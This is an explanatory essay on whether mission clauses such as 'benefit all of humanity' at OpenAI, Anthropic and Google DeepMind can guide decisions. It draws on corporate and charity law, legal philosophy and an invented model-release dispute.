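# Can a mission to "benefit all of humanity" guide an AI developer's decisions?

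## What do AI developers' missions say, and what would it mean for one to guide a decision?

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say they exist to benefit humanity, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Such a statement is a mission clause, whether it appears in the organisation's founding legal document or only on a web page.

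Suppose one of these developers has finished training a new model. Its safety team wants three more months of testing, because in early tests the model behaved in ways that nobody can yet explain. Its product team wants to release the model now. Both teams cite the mission. The safety team argues that a dangerous model benefits nobody. The product team answers that each month of delay keeps a useful tool from the people it would help and lets a rival who may be less careful take the lead.

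Both could be sincere, and both could cite real documents. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, warns about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A few lines later, it says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The product team could also cite OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which the company's lawyers presented free access to ChatGPT, which then had more than 500 million users, as delivering on the mission.

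### The wording and how it changed

OpenAI's oldest statement of purpose is in its certificate of incorporation. A copy dated 8 December 2015 is in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's registry of charities. The specific purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The founders wrote that the technology "will benefit the public" and that OpenAI would try to make it open source "when applicable". The corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person". The certificate does not contain the words "humanity" or "safe".

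The word "humanity" appeared three days later, in the public announcement of OpenAI's founding. OpenAI used the same line in September 2016, when it applied to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, for tax exemption as a charity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the goal OpenAI gave in the application, which was to develop digital intelligence in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". OpenAI also told the IRS that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission", according to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

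In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI introduced the mission statement it still uses, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This shifted the aim from OpenAI's own research to how AGI turns out, whoever builds it. OpenAI added that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach that outcome. In April 2020 OpenAI wrote the mission into its certificate. Not For Private Gain (2025), by a group of former employees, academics and nonprofits opposed to the company's later restructuring, quotes the amended purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

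OpenAI also describes its mission in its annual tax returns, where US charities must give a brief mission statement. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the entries for 2016 to 2024. In the 2018 return, OpenAI dropped its wish to share its plans openly. In the 2021 return, it changed its aim from wanting to "help the world build safe AI technology" to developing and deploying such technology itself. In the 2022 return, it added the word "safely" to describe building AI "that safely benefits humanity". In the 2024 return, which OpenAI filed in late 2025 according to the Fletcher School at Tufts University, it cut the entry to the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. This removed "safely" and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been in every earlier return.

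For a dispute like the one above, the deletion of the phrase about financial return arguably matters more than the deletion of "safely", which commentators have mostly focused on. Both teams would maintain that their plan is safe enough, so "safely" favors neither, whereas the phrase about financial return ruled out one of the product team's arguments, revenue. OpenAI treats the shorter wording as a rephrasing. In the explanation that Fortune (2026) quotes, OpenAI describes safety as part of how it planned to achieve the mission, "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The shorter wording had also been in the certificate for more than four years by then. The edit therefore changed what OpenAI tells the tax authority but not its directors' legal purpose, although, as Willison points out, the IRS can use the entry to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax status.

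Anthropic's wording has changed less than OpenAI's. Willison (2026) found in a companion post that Anthropic's 2021 certificate committed it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions shorten the ending to "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind's mission, which Lévesque takes from the laboratory's website, is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Both companies use "responsibly" where OpenAI once used "safely", and neither defines the word in its mission statement.

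### Which texts bind, and whom

A purpose in a certificate of incorporation binds the people who run the corporation, so the purposes in OpenAI's and Anthropic's certificates are binding. OpenAI's Charter and DeepMind's sentence are statements published on websites, which generally are not. The tax filings create no duty to the public, but the IRS may hold a charity to them.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled a company called OpenAI Group since October 2025, and the two have the same mission. The company's certificate of incorporation includes that mission but omits the more specific promises in OpenAI's Charter, such as the promise to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) concludes that, because of this omission, the promise does not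 legally bind the company.

The Charter's statement that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" sounds more legal than it is. A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of a director or trustee to act with loyalty and care towards an organisation or its purpose. Such duties come from law, and a company cannot create one towards humanity by announcing it. The nearest legal equivalent is in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, under which the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries.

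Who can enforce a mission clause depends on the legal form of the organisation that adopted it. Four forms matter for AI developers.

| Form | Whom or what the people in charge must serve | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation (Alphabet, Google's parent) | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders |
| Nonprofit corporation (OpenAI Foundation) | The organisation and its charitable purpose | Mainly a state attorney general |
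| Public benefit corporation, or PBC (OpenAI Group, Anthropic) | A balance of shareholders, people the company affects, and a stated public benefit | Shareholders with a large enough holding |
| Charitable trust | The charitable purpose for which someone gave the property | An attorney general, a trustee and, in some states, the donor |

The request for three more months of testing would be treated differently under each. Alphabet's directors could grant it if they thought a bad release would cost the company more than a late one, and courts give directors wide latitude in such judgments. But shareholders who sued over the decision would argue about Alphabet's interests, and people outside the company would have no claim based on DeepMind's sentence about humanity.

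A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its board cannot treat profit as the goal. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case that Not For Private Gain cites, the court held that those who control a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The board would have to ask which option better serves the purpose. Very few people could challenge its answer, though. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws made the sitting directors the organisation's only members and gave them the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. That left the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets. These officials do act on large questions, and Delaware's attorney general spent more than a year examining OpenAI's restructuring, according to her department's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025),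 but the same effort over one release date seems very unlikely.

Descriptions of what a PBC's directors must do differ. OpenAI's website describes a PBC as a company "required to advance its stated mission". The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) makes the weaker claim that the form *allows* directors to pursue the public benefit and the interests of affected people alongside shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that directors must balance all three, which is the closest of these descriptions to the Delaware statute. The statute assigns no weights to the three interests, so one board could grant the extra testing and another could refuse it, and both could truthfully report that they had balanced the interests.

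The supposed beneficiaries cannot object either, because a PBC's directors owe the public no duty that it can enforce, as Not For Private Gain stressed in its open letter. In a follow-up letter, the group added that directors also have no primary duty to the mission by default. OpenAI Group's certificate departs from that default on safety and security, where directors may consider only the mission. The right to sue belongs to shareholders, who often have a financial interest in an earlier release. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, opens that group to new investors, but most shareholders will still have the same financial interest.

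In a charitable trust, someone gives money or other assets for a purpose that the law counts as charitable, and whoever holds those assets must use them for that purpose. OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk has accused the organisation of breaking such a trust. In *Musk v. Altman*, after a hearing in January 2026, a federal court in California said that a trust requires the giver's intention to create one, some property, and a charitable purpose. An outright gift for a charity's general purposes does not qualify, while a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, does. Musk maintains that he gave about $38 million on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source. The court accepted that a donor could sue but left open whether he had attached those terms. Even if he proved that he had, his claim would concern who owns the technology and who profits from it, and the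 trust would probably not govern decisions such as whether to release a model in March or in June.

### Three tests

A mission guides a decision only if its wording narrows the choice for someone who accepts it. A mission can also influence a company without guiding any particular decision. For example, it may attract employees who care about safety, or give executives language for announcing decisions they have already made. Three tests show how far a clause in a mission narrows a choice.

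A clause excludes an option only if it rules out a course of action however its supporters describe it, not just one argument for it. The 2015 certificate clearly excludes a few options, since it forbids OpenAI to pass any of its income or assets to a director. While OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", its product team could not have defended an early release simply as profitable, but it could have defended the same release as a way to pay for the mission, so the release would still have been an option. OpenAI's lawyers reasoned this way in 2025, when they wrote that without more capital the organisation would fall behind richer companies with no commitment to safe and beneficial AI.

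A mission could guide the dispute over testing by ranking the options that remain, which are releasing now and waiting three months. Both are lawful and have a plausible link to human benefit. To rank them, a clause would need an order of priority, for instance that a developer must resolve unexplained behaviour before it considers the advantages of speed. OpenAI's Charter sets such an order for one situation, in which OpenAI is to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first and help it instead. The Charter also has passages on safety and on staying at the cutting edge, but it does not rank them for an ordinary choice between more testing and an earlier release. Anthropic's "long-term" gives directors a reason not to judge by next quarter's results, but it does not settle the dispute either, because the product team's argument that careful companies must stay ahead of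 careless ones is also about the long term.

To pass, the clause must let an outsider, such as a judge, an attorney general, a journalist or a user of the model, work out which team was right. The outsider would have the same test results, forecasts and news about competitors as the two teams. The clause fails if the outsider must first decide how much risk to some people is worth how much help to others, because the answer then comes from the outsider's own values, and a second outsider with different values will reach a different one. Legal review can hide this failure. A judge may uphold the directors' decision because they acted loyally and with care, without deciding whether the extra three months would have served humanity better.

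The tests are informative when well-informed people disagree and each option has honest defenders. Every clause quoted above rules out releasing a model that its makers expect to cause mass death, but almost anyone would reject that release without a mission. A clause that passes the tests can still be unwise. A rule that no model may go on sale with less than six months of testing would let any outsider settle the dispute between the two teams by checking the dates, but it could be the wrong rule for that model.

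## What does "benefit all of humanity" leave undecided?

The safety team and the product team can both cite OpenAI's mission because its key phrase leaves much undecided, in more than one way. A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, as with "bank", and vague when it has one meaning but no clear boundary, as with "tall". A sentence can also omit something that a decision depends on, even when every word is clear. A courier instructed to deliver a parcel to 12 Mill Lane, for example, does not know whether to go today or next week.

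Ambiguity, vagueness and missing detail need different repairs. Nordgren (2023), in *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, examined how governments responding to COVID-19 applied the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that authorities should act against a serious threat before the evidence is complete. For Nordgren, reducing ambiguity means settling which type of threat or action the principle covers, and reducing vagueness means settling what degree of it is enough. Missing detail has to be added to the text. The difference matters for a mission because closer reading helps mostly with ambiguity. A company's early letters and minutes may show which of two meanings the founders intended, but they will rarely show where the founders would have drawn a line they never discussed.

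### Word by word

"Benefit" could mean access to a useful tool, a higher income, better health, or more of whatever people want, and a person can gain one of these while losing another. When OpenAI's lawyers counted free access to ChatGPT as delivering on the mission, they treated access as the benefit. But a translator who uses ChatGPT for free and loses most of her clients to it is worse off.

Health policy has the same difficulty with "equal moral concern," which sounds narrower than "benefit all of humanity." *On value compatibility* (2025) lists seven readings of the phrase in the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, including equal spending per person, equal access for equal need, and equal health. A government could spend equally on everyone and still fall far short of equal health, because some people need much more care than others. "Benefit" is also vague. A model that saved everyone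 one minute a year would benefit them, but OpenAI almost certainly means more than that.

Benefiting "all of humanity" could mean increasing the total benefit or benefiting each person. Moral philosophers have long been divided over a similar choice. *Putting Public Health Ethics into Practice* explains that a utilitarian looks for the action with the greatest overall benefit, however unevenly people share it, while other theories give each individual rights that a larger total cannot override. OpenAI has used wording that fits each reading. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, it wrote of "humanity as a whole", which fits the total. "All of humanity" suggests each person, although it can also simply mean the species.

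If "benefit all of humanity" refers only to the total benefit, large gains for a few can outweigh losses for most people. If it means that each person must gain, one person's loss is enough to rule out a release, and almost every important technology has left some people worse off. A weaker standard could require that everyone can expect to gain when the decision is made, or that no large group loses. The mission does not specify which of these standards OpenAI's directors should use.

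"Humanity" may or may not include people who have not been born yet. Anthropic's phrase "the long-term benefit of humanity" makes it hard to ignore them, but it does not specify how much their interests should count or how many of them there will be. People also disagree about whether someone who is never born because of a catastrophe has lost anything.

The remaining gaps are missing details. Benefiting people means leaving them better off than they would otherwise have been, but the mission leaves the baseline undefined. The baseline could be today's world, a world where nobody builds AGI, or one where a less careful rival builds it. The product team's argument about rivals depends entirely on which baseline is used.

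The mission also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI promises to "ensure" that AGI benefits humanity, but no developer can guarantee that, so some chance of disaster must be tolerable. Nordgren finds a similar gap in the precautionary principle, which needs thresholds for how serious and how urgent a threat must be, and a decision about whether authorities are then required or only allowed to act.

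Governments filled that gap in conflicting ways. The Swedish Corona Commission, which reviewed Sweden's response to the pandemic, concluded that precaution had called for promptly closing indoor settings such as restaurants and temporarily banning entry to the country, but it was not convinced that precaution called for lockdowns. Many other countries imposed lockdowns, citing precaution.

### An invented release decision

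This example and its figures are invented. A developer has finished a model and can hold it back, release it now, release it in stages, or release it carelessly, skipping most of the testing. Two billion people would have access to the model and six billion would not. The table gives the average gain per person compared with holding back, in arbitrary units of well-being, and the chance that the release leads to a catastrophe in which every person loses 100 units. Holding back carries no risk.

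| Option | Each person with access (2bn) | Each person without access (6bn) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −1 | 0.1% |
| Staged release | +4 | +0.5 | 0.01% |
| Careless release | +9 | −2 | 0.2% |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected total, in billions of units, is

2 × (gain with access) + 6 × (gain without access) − 100 × (chance of catastrophe) × (billions of people who count).

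Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the total for release now is 20 − 6 − 0.8 = 13.2. Now suppose that 1,000 billion people will live later, that they gain nothing from the release itself, and that each of them would also lose 100 units in a catastrophe. Including them raises the last term from 0.8 to 100.8, and the total falls to −86.8. The "everyone gains" reading doesn't use a total. An option satisfies it if both groups can expect to be better off after subtracting each person's share of the risk, such as 0.1 units for release now, from the gain.

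| Option | Total, people now alive | Expected gain per person, with / without access | Total with 1,000bn future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +13.2 | +9.9 / −1.1 | −86.8 |
| Staged release | +10.92 | +3.99 / +0.49 | +0.92 |
| Careless release | +4.4 | +8.8 / −2.2 | −195.6 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

Careless release is worse than release now in every column. It is worse for people with access, worse for people without, and more dangerous, so the mission excludes it on any reading of "all" or "humanity". This has some practical value, since a developer might be tempted to release carelessly to save the cost of testing. But the exclusion depends on release now being available. If the only alternative were to hold the model back, someone who looked at the total for people now alive would choose careless release.

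The order of the other three options depends on whose gains count and how they are compared. Release now ranks first if we add up the gains of everyone alive. Staged release is the only option from which everyone gains, and it also ranks first once future people count, with holding back a close second. Counting about 25 billion future people, rather than 1,000 billion, is enough to put staged release ahead of release now.

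Suppose the safety team revises the risk of staged release from 0.01% to 0.02%. With future people included, the expected loss doubles from 10.08 to 20.16, the total for staged release falls to −9.16, and holding back becomes the best option. The best options on the other two readings stay the same. Three directors who accepted the same mission and agreed on every number would then choose three different options. Staged release stops being the best option with future people included once its risk passes about 0.011%, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe to within a thousandth of a percentage point.

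Changing the baseline can also reverse a verdict. Suppose a rival will make the careless release if and only if this developer holds back. Compared with that outcome, release now leaves both groups 1.1 units per person better off, so it passes the "everyone gains" test it failed before. Staged release, at the original risk, now fails the test because people with access get 4.81 units less than they would from the rival's release.

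In the example, the figures make the ranking of the options depend on the reading, but not every decision is like that. If one option is safer and better for every group, all the readings agree. Many real decisions are probably like this, and the staff of an AI company would not argue about them for long.

A developer could try to settle what the mission leaves undecided by adopting a moral theory. Utilitarianism, for example, would interpret benefiting "all" as increasing total welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, hopes of this kind faded quickly in medical ethics, because no theory won general agreement, followers of the same theory disagreed with each other, and a theory typically leaves several policies acceptable without deciding between them. An AI developer would face the same problems, since two utilitarians could still disagree about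 future people, and so about whether to release the model now.

### Clear cases and disputed ones

All general language is somewhat loose in this way, yet people still manage to follow general rules. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) explained how, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a "core of settled meaning" if people are to communicate at all, and that a margin of debatable cases, which he called the penumbra, surrounds this core.

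Nobody can deduce the answer to a marginal case from the rule, so someone has to decide whether a bicycle counts and take responsibility for the consequences. Hart thought one such decision could still be sounder than another, but for reasons other than logic, such as a view of what the law ought to be.

Hart's account fits the mission up to a point. The mission excludes careless release, so that option lies in the core, and the choice among the other three lies in the margin. But a park keeper mostly turns away cars, which are clear cases, while the board of an AI company mostly receives decisions that nobody lower down could settle. The park keeper can also compare a bicycle with a car, feature by feature, because everyone agrees that a car is a vehicle. The board has no agreed example of AGI benefiting all of humanity to compare with a proposed release.

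Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, doubted that a rule's words settle even the core cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is ordinarily a vehicle, yet it is doubtful that the rule should keep the memorial out. Schauer summarises Fuller as concluding that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

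Asking what the park rule is for can help decide whether the truck is allowed. If the rule exists to keep the park quiet and safe, the memorial can stay. Asking what a mission is for helps much less, because a mission already states the organisation's purpose. A director who is unsure how to read it can look only to evidence of what the founders wanted, and OpenAI's founders have disagreed about that in court. Hart and Fuller together explain how a loosely worded rule can work, but their explanation depends on standard cases and a background purpose, and the mission has little of either.

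### Contested or merely confused

A more hopeful view is that a phrase can be worth keeping because people argue about it. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some disputes about the meaning of a word are genuine even though they never end, with respectable arguments on each side. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life.

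Gallie illustrated the point with an imaginary sport, similar to skittles, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. The sport has no points or official judges. One team concentrates on bowling fast, another on bowling straight, and others on height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it the champions and try to win over the other teams' supporters. They disagree about which team is best because they have different ideas of what it means to play well.

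On Gallie's account, a concept is essentially contested if people use it to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can rank in different orders, and if new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. They must also know that others use the concept differently, and must defend their own use against theirs. "Benefit all of humanity" meets all of these conditions. The product team and the safety team rank its parts differently, much as Gallie's bowling teams disagree about whether bowling fast or bowling straight matters more, and each knows what the other thinks.

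Gallie saw that these conditions do not separate a contested concept from a confused one, where people mean different things by the same word, so he added two more. The rivals must all derive their use of the word from an original exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their competition develops the exemplar's achievement as well as circumstances allow. Democrats of many kinds, for instance, look back to a long tradition of revolts against inequality, including the French Revolution.

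The mission does badly on both of Gallie's conditions, a shared exemplar and productive competition. AI developers have no shared exemplar of the kind that democrats have. The nearest candidate at OpenAI is its founding in 2015, and Musk and OpenAI disagree about what the founders promised. Gallie warned that competition might frustrate the achievement that the rivals all praise, or do too much harm in other ways, such as by impoverishing the players. Competition among AI developers may well produce better ideas about how to benefit people, but it also gives each developer a reason to cut its testing short, the danger OpenAI's Charter describes. Gallie thought democracy a very vague concept but not a hopelessly vague one like "the cause of right", and "benefit all of humanity" is arguably closer to the cause of right.

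Even if the phrase met every condition, Gallie's theory would not settle the dispute over testing. He thought it impossible to find a general principle for deciding which team had played best. His theory explains why sincere colleagues can go on arguing about a mission for years, and it gives each side a reason to take the other's arguments seriously. But the label "essentially contested" can also become an excuse for leaving the mission vague. Karklina (2022), who writes about human dignity in international human rights law, observes that calling a vague concept essentially contested is tempting because it relieves the concept's users of the pressure to define it.

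### Making the phrase more specific

A developer that responds to pressure to define its terms can do so by adding detail to the mission. In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson described a method for this, which he called specification. It makes a general norm more definite by adding clauses about who, what, when, where, why and how. For example, a hospital might specify "respect patients' autonomy" as "when patients can no longer decide for themselves, follow the instructions they wrote while they could."

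In *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Furlan sets out Richardson's conditions for specifying a norm, that is, replacing it with a more specific one. Whatever would satisfy the new norm, if it held without exception, must also satisfy the old one. The new norm must also add something substantive and relevant to the old one. "Release every model as widely as possible" is not a specification of OpenAI's mission, because a company could follow it exactly and leave humanity worse off. "Benefit all of humanity by widening access in stages, and only while people without access are not losing" looks more like a specification.

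But the first condition only works if people already know what satisfies the original norm. A director who judges by total benefit would deny that this staged rule respects the mission, since in the invented example it gives up 2.28 billion units for people now alive. That director would instead propose "release whenever the expected total gain is largest", which would also meet the condition under the director's own reading of the mission. Richardson's conditions can reveal a substitution, such as wide release in place of benefit, but they do not settle which of two honest readings of "all" to use.

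One of Richardson's own examples shows both the appeal of the method and the worry about it. Van der Wilt, Grutters and colleagues (2018) summarize it in *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation*. The parents of a severely malformed newborn want doctors to let the child die by withholding food and water. Three norms bear on the case: killing innocent people is generally wrong, doctors should generally respect parents' reasonable choices about their children, and doctors should generally act in their patients' best interests.

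The norm against killing innocent people seems to conflict with the norm of respecting parents' choices when parents ask doctors to let their child die. Richardson suggests that the people deliberating might ask why it is wrong to kill innocent people, answer that persons deserve respect because they are self-conscious, and so narrow the norm against killing to cover only people who are self-conscious or could become so. If the child almost certainly never will be self-conscious, this norm no longer forbids letting the child die. If the child has some prospect of becoming self-conscious, the deliberators might instead narrow the norm about parents to cover only choices that respect the child's rights. The doctors could then refuse the parents' request.

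A sceptic will say that the deliberators first decided what should happen to the child, then narrowed whichever norm conflicted with that decision. An AI company could likewise decide to release a model in March for commercial reasons, then announce that "humanity" means people alive today and "benefit" means access. Furlan raises the related objection that people must already have ranked the norms to know which one to narrow, and that Richardson's supporters have not yet given a satisfactory way to compare rival specifications.

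Furlan also argues that a specification cannot both preserve a norm and change its content, but this argument seems weaker. Adding "by Friday" to the instruction about the parcel changes what the courier has to do, but a courier who delivers by Friday still follows the original instruction.

Richardson answers the sceptic with a test of coherence. A new clause has to fit with everything else its proponents are committed to. The general norm should help to explain the specification, which should in turn support the norm. Van der Wilt and colleagues describe specifications as "not fixed but not arbitrary either". Doctors who adopt the clause about self-consciousness must apply it to every other patient who will never be self-conscious, including a child whose parents want treatment to continue. If they find that unacceptable, they have a reason to drop or revise the clause.

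The need to be consistent about who counts constrains a company that makes many decisions. Suppose that in March a developer defends the choice to release now by counting only people alive today. In June it refuses to publish the model's weights, the numbers that would let anyone run or modify a copy, because misuse could harm later generations. If later generations counted in June, they also counted in March, when release now had an expected total of −86.8. The company must find a relevant difference between the two cases or admit that one of the decisions was wrong. *The ethical canary* (2024) proposes a similar check for bodies that set priorities in health care, which would systematically compare their official policies with their judgments in many individual cases. An outsider could run the same check on an AI developer only if the developer published its reasons for each decision.

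Two developers could both pass this test of coherence and still disagree about the release, if one counted only present people in every decision and the other always counted 1,000 billion future ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem with the computer scientists' phrase "Garbage in, garbage out". A set of moral beliefs can fit together well yet rest on convictions that later generations reject, as happened with views that denied equality to women and minorities. Checking for coherence is therefore a good way to catch a company that picks its answer case by case, but it is of little use against one that has long stuck to a convenient reading.

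How serious this limit is depends on what one expects a broad principle to do, which bioethicists have debated for decades. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress built the most influential approach in their field on four principles: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected that, without a theory to connect the principles, there is "no unified guide to action". According to *Compassionate Principlism*, people who use the principles must therefore bring in outside values to reach a decision. The economist Michael Jensen made the same complaint about companies with several goals.

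Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, does not consider the remaining discretion a defect, since principles can guide a judgment without dictating it. Annoni (2026) argues that the two camps cannot settle the matter, because one derives norms from systematic moral theory while the other begins with practice. For a mission clause, the objection to discretion is more pressing than Beauchamp's defense of it, because doctors who use his principles have four of them and many discussed cases, while OpenAI's directors have one phrase. If that phrase leaves the choice to their discretion, an outsider cannot use it to check whether they chose well.

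### Agreeing on the decision without agreeing on the reason

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) suggests a way around the problem. He observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstract idea, they turn to something more specific.

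Such an agreement is possible in the invented example. At the original figures, staged release is the first choice of the director who wants everyone to gain and of the director who counts future people, and the second choice of the director who adds up present gains. All three could vote for it for different reasons without discussing what "all" means. The safety and product teams could likewise agree to release their model to a few thousand users for six weeks, because the safety team wants evidence about the unexplained behaviour and the product team wants customers.

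An agreement like this can settle a dispute, but the mission contributes little to it, since the teams could reach the same compromise without one. The agreement is also fragile. If the risk of staged release is 0.02%, all three directors still rank it first or second, but the director who counts future people must now vote for an option that, by that director's own estimate, leaves humanity worse off than doing nothing.

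Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract formulations such as "freedom of speech" and "equality under the law". Abstract agreements let people who disagree deeply adopt a constitution together. OpenAI's mission has probably helped in a similar way, since researchers, investors and executives with very different ideas of benefit could all accept it. But people who live under a constitution also need agreements on particular practices. Much of what "freedom of speech" now means to an American official comes from judges' decisions in individual cases, and there is no comparable body of decisions for "benefit all of humanity".

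## What will a court decide about a purpose this broad?

Judges could in principle build up the meaning of "benefit all of humanity" case by case, as they have done with "freedom of speech". They have dealt with gifts to vaguely described good causes for centuries. English judges settled the main rules about such gifts early in the nineteenth century, and American courts inherited them. Under these rules a very broad purpose is valid as long as it is charitable, but a judge can uphold a trustee's decision without working out what the purpose requires.

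### Why a vague charity is valid and a vague private trust is not

Ann Cracherode left what remained of her estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of. The bishop claimed nothing for himself. Her relatives argued that the gift was too indefinite to be a trust, and in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* they won before Sir William Grant in 1804 and again before the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, in 1805.

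Grant reasoned that a trust needs someone who can ask a court to enforce it. In a private trust this is the beneficiary, such as a niece who can sue if the trustee spends the money left for her on himself. But nobody could show that the bishop owed them a share of Cracherode's gift. Eldon added that a judge must be able to review how a trustee runs a trust, and to take over if the trustee dies. A judge can do neither without being able to tell good administration from bad. If no court could correct the bishop, he would in effect own the money, so he had to hold it for the relatives instead.

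Eldon was asking for a way to tell from the words and the facts whether the person in charge has gone wrong. An outsider needs roughly the same from a mission clause.

If Cracherode had written "charity", the gift would have been valid, although in everyday speech "charity" is hardly more precise than "benevolence". The law treats the two words differently. An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, so a charitable trust does not need a beneficiary who can sue. If the donor has left no plan for spending the money, a court can draw one up, called a scheme. "Charity" also has a legal meaning, which judges developed from a list in the preamble to a statute of 1601 that included help for the poor, schools and the repair of bridges. That meaning lets a judge decide whether a payment is charitable. It doesn't help decide whether a school would have been a better choice than a bridge, which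 charity law leaves to the trustee.

English judges enforced the limits of "charity" strictly. Caleb Diplock left the residue of his estate to "charitable or benevolent" objects, which his executors were to choose. They had given more than £200,000 to 139 charities before his relatives sued. In *Chichester Diocesan Fund v Simpson* (1944), a majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the word "or" allowed the executors to pick objects that were benevolent but not charitable. The whole gift failed, even though the executors had picked only charities. It would almost certainly have stood if Diplock had written "and" instead of "or". Lord Simonds explained that people must decide for themselves who inherits their property and can leave that decision to their executors only when the gift is for charity. After the ruling, the relatives pursued the charities for the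 money and largely succeeded.

The American version of the exception is in section 28 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of trust law by the American Law Institute that US courts often follow. Its categories of charitable purpose include the advancement of knowledge and a catch-all, "other purposes that are beneficial to the community". In January 2026, a federal judge quoted the section's comments in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. According to the comments, there is "no fixed standard" for what benefits the community, because a community's interests vary with time and place. A trust simply "for charitable purposes" is also valid, so a donor need not name a specific purpose.

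"Benefit all of humanity" would be risky wording on its own, since a company that sells cheap refrigerators benefits humanity without being a charity. OpenAI avoided the problem by also limiting its nonprofit to charitable purposes. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, reports that the same judge drew attention to the words "exclusively for charitable" in OpenAI's certificates of incorporation. But this limit still leaves directors wide discretion. Directors who honestly wanted to serve the public could release a model in March, in June or never, and each choice could be charitable.

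### The Buck Trust

A court can redirect charitable property to a similar purpose when the original purpose has failed. Lawyers call this power cy-près, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". In the best-known American cy-près dispute, a foundation asked a court to redirect money, arguing that it would do more good elsewhere.

Beryl Buck, a widow who lived in Marin County, north of San Francisco, died in 1975. She left most of her estate to the San Francisco Foundation, which made grants in five counties around the bay. Her will required the foundation to spend the money on the needy of Marin and on other charitable, religious or educational purposes in that county. The estate was worth around $10 million, mainly in shares of a small oil company. Shell bought the company in 1979, and by the mid-1980s the trust held more than $300 million to spend in one of the richest counties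 in the United States.

In 1984 the foundation asked the court for permission to spend part of the income in its other four counties. It argued that Buck had not foreseen the increase and would have wanted to help a wider area if she had. It also argued that a dollar would relieve much more hardship in a poorer county than in Marin. California's attorney general and Marin's officials opposed the request. They replied that Buck had named the county in plain words and that Marin had poor residents too. They also argued that no donor could rely on any condition if trustees could move money whenever they found a better use for it.

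Judge Homer Thompson refused the foundation's request in 1986, after a trial of several months. The court could change Buck's purpose under cy-près only if it had become illegal, impossible or impracticable, and it had not, because Marin could still use the money. He held that a purpose is not impracticable merely because the money would do more good elsewhere. He thought a test based on effectiveness would be too subjective and would let trustees replace a donor's wishes with their own. The foundation gave up the trust, and a new foundation based in Marin took it over.

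The foundation may well have been right about where the money would do more good. Judge Thompson did not have to decide that, because a better use was not a ground for changing the will. The American Law Institute's current Restatement has since widened cy-près slightly, by also allowing a court to redirect money when the original purpose has become wasteful. But under its official comments, a merely better use is still not enough.

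Anyone who argues from "benefit all of humanity" has to compare how much good different choices would do, as the San Francisco Foundation did. Judge Thompson could decide the case without making that comparison because Buck's will also set a clear limit on spending, to one county. OpenAI's mission has no such limit, so a judge who declined to compare the benefits of an early release with those of a late one would have nothing else in the mission to apply.

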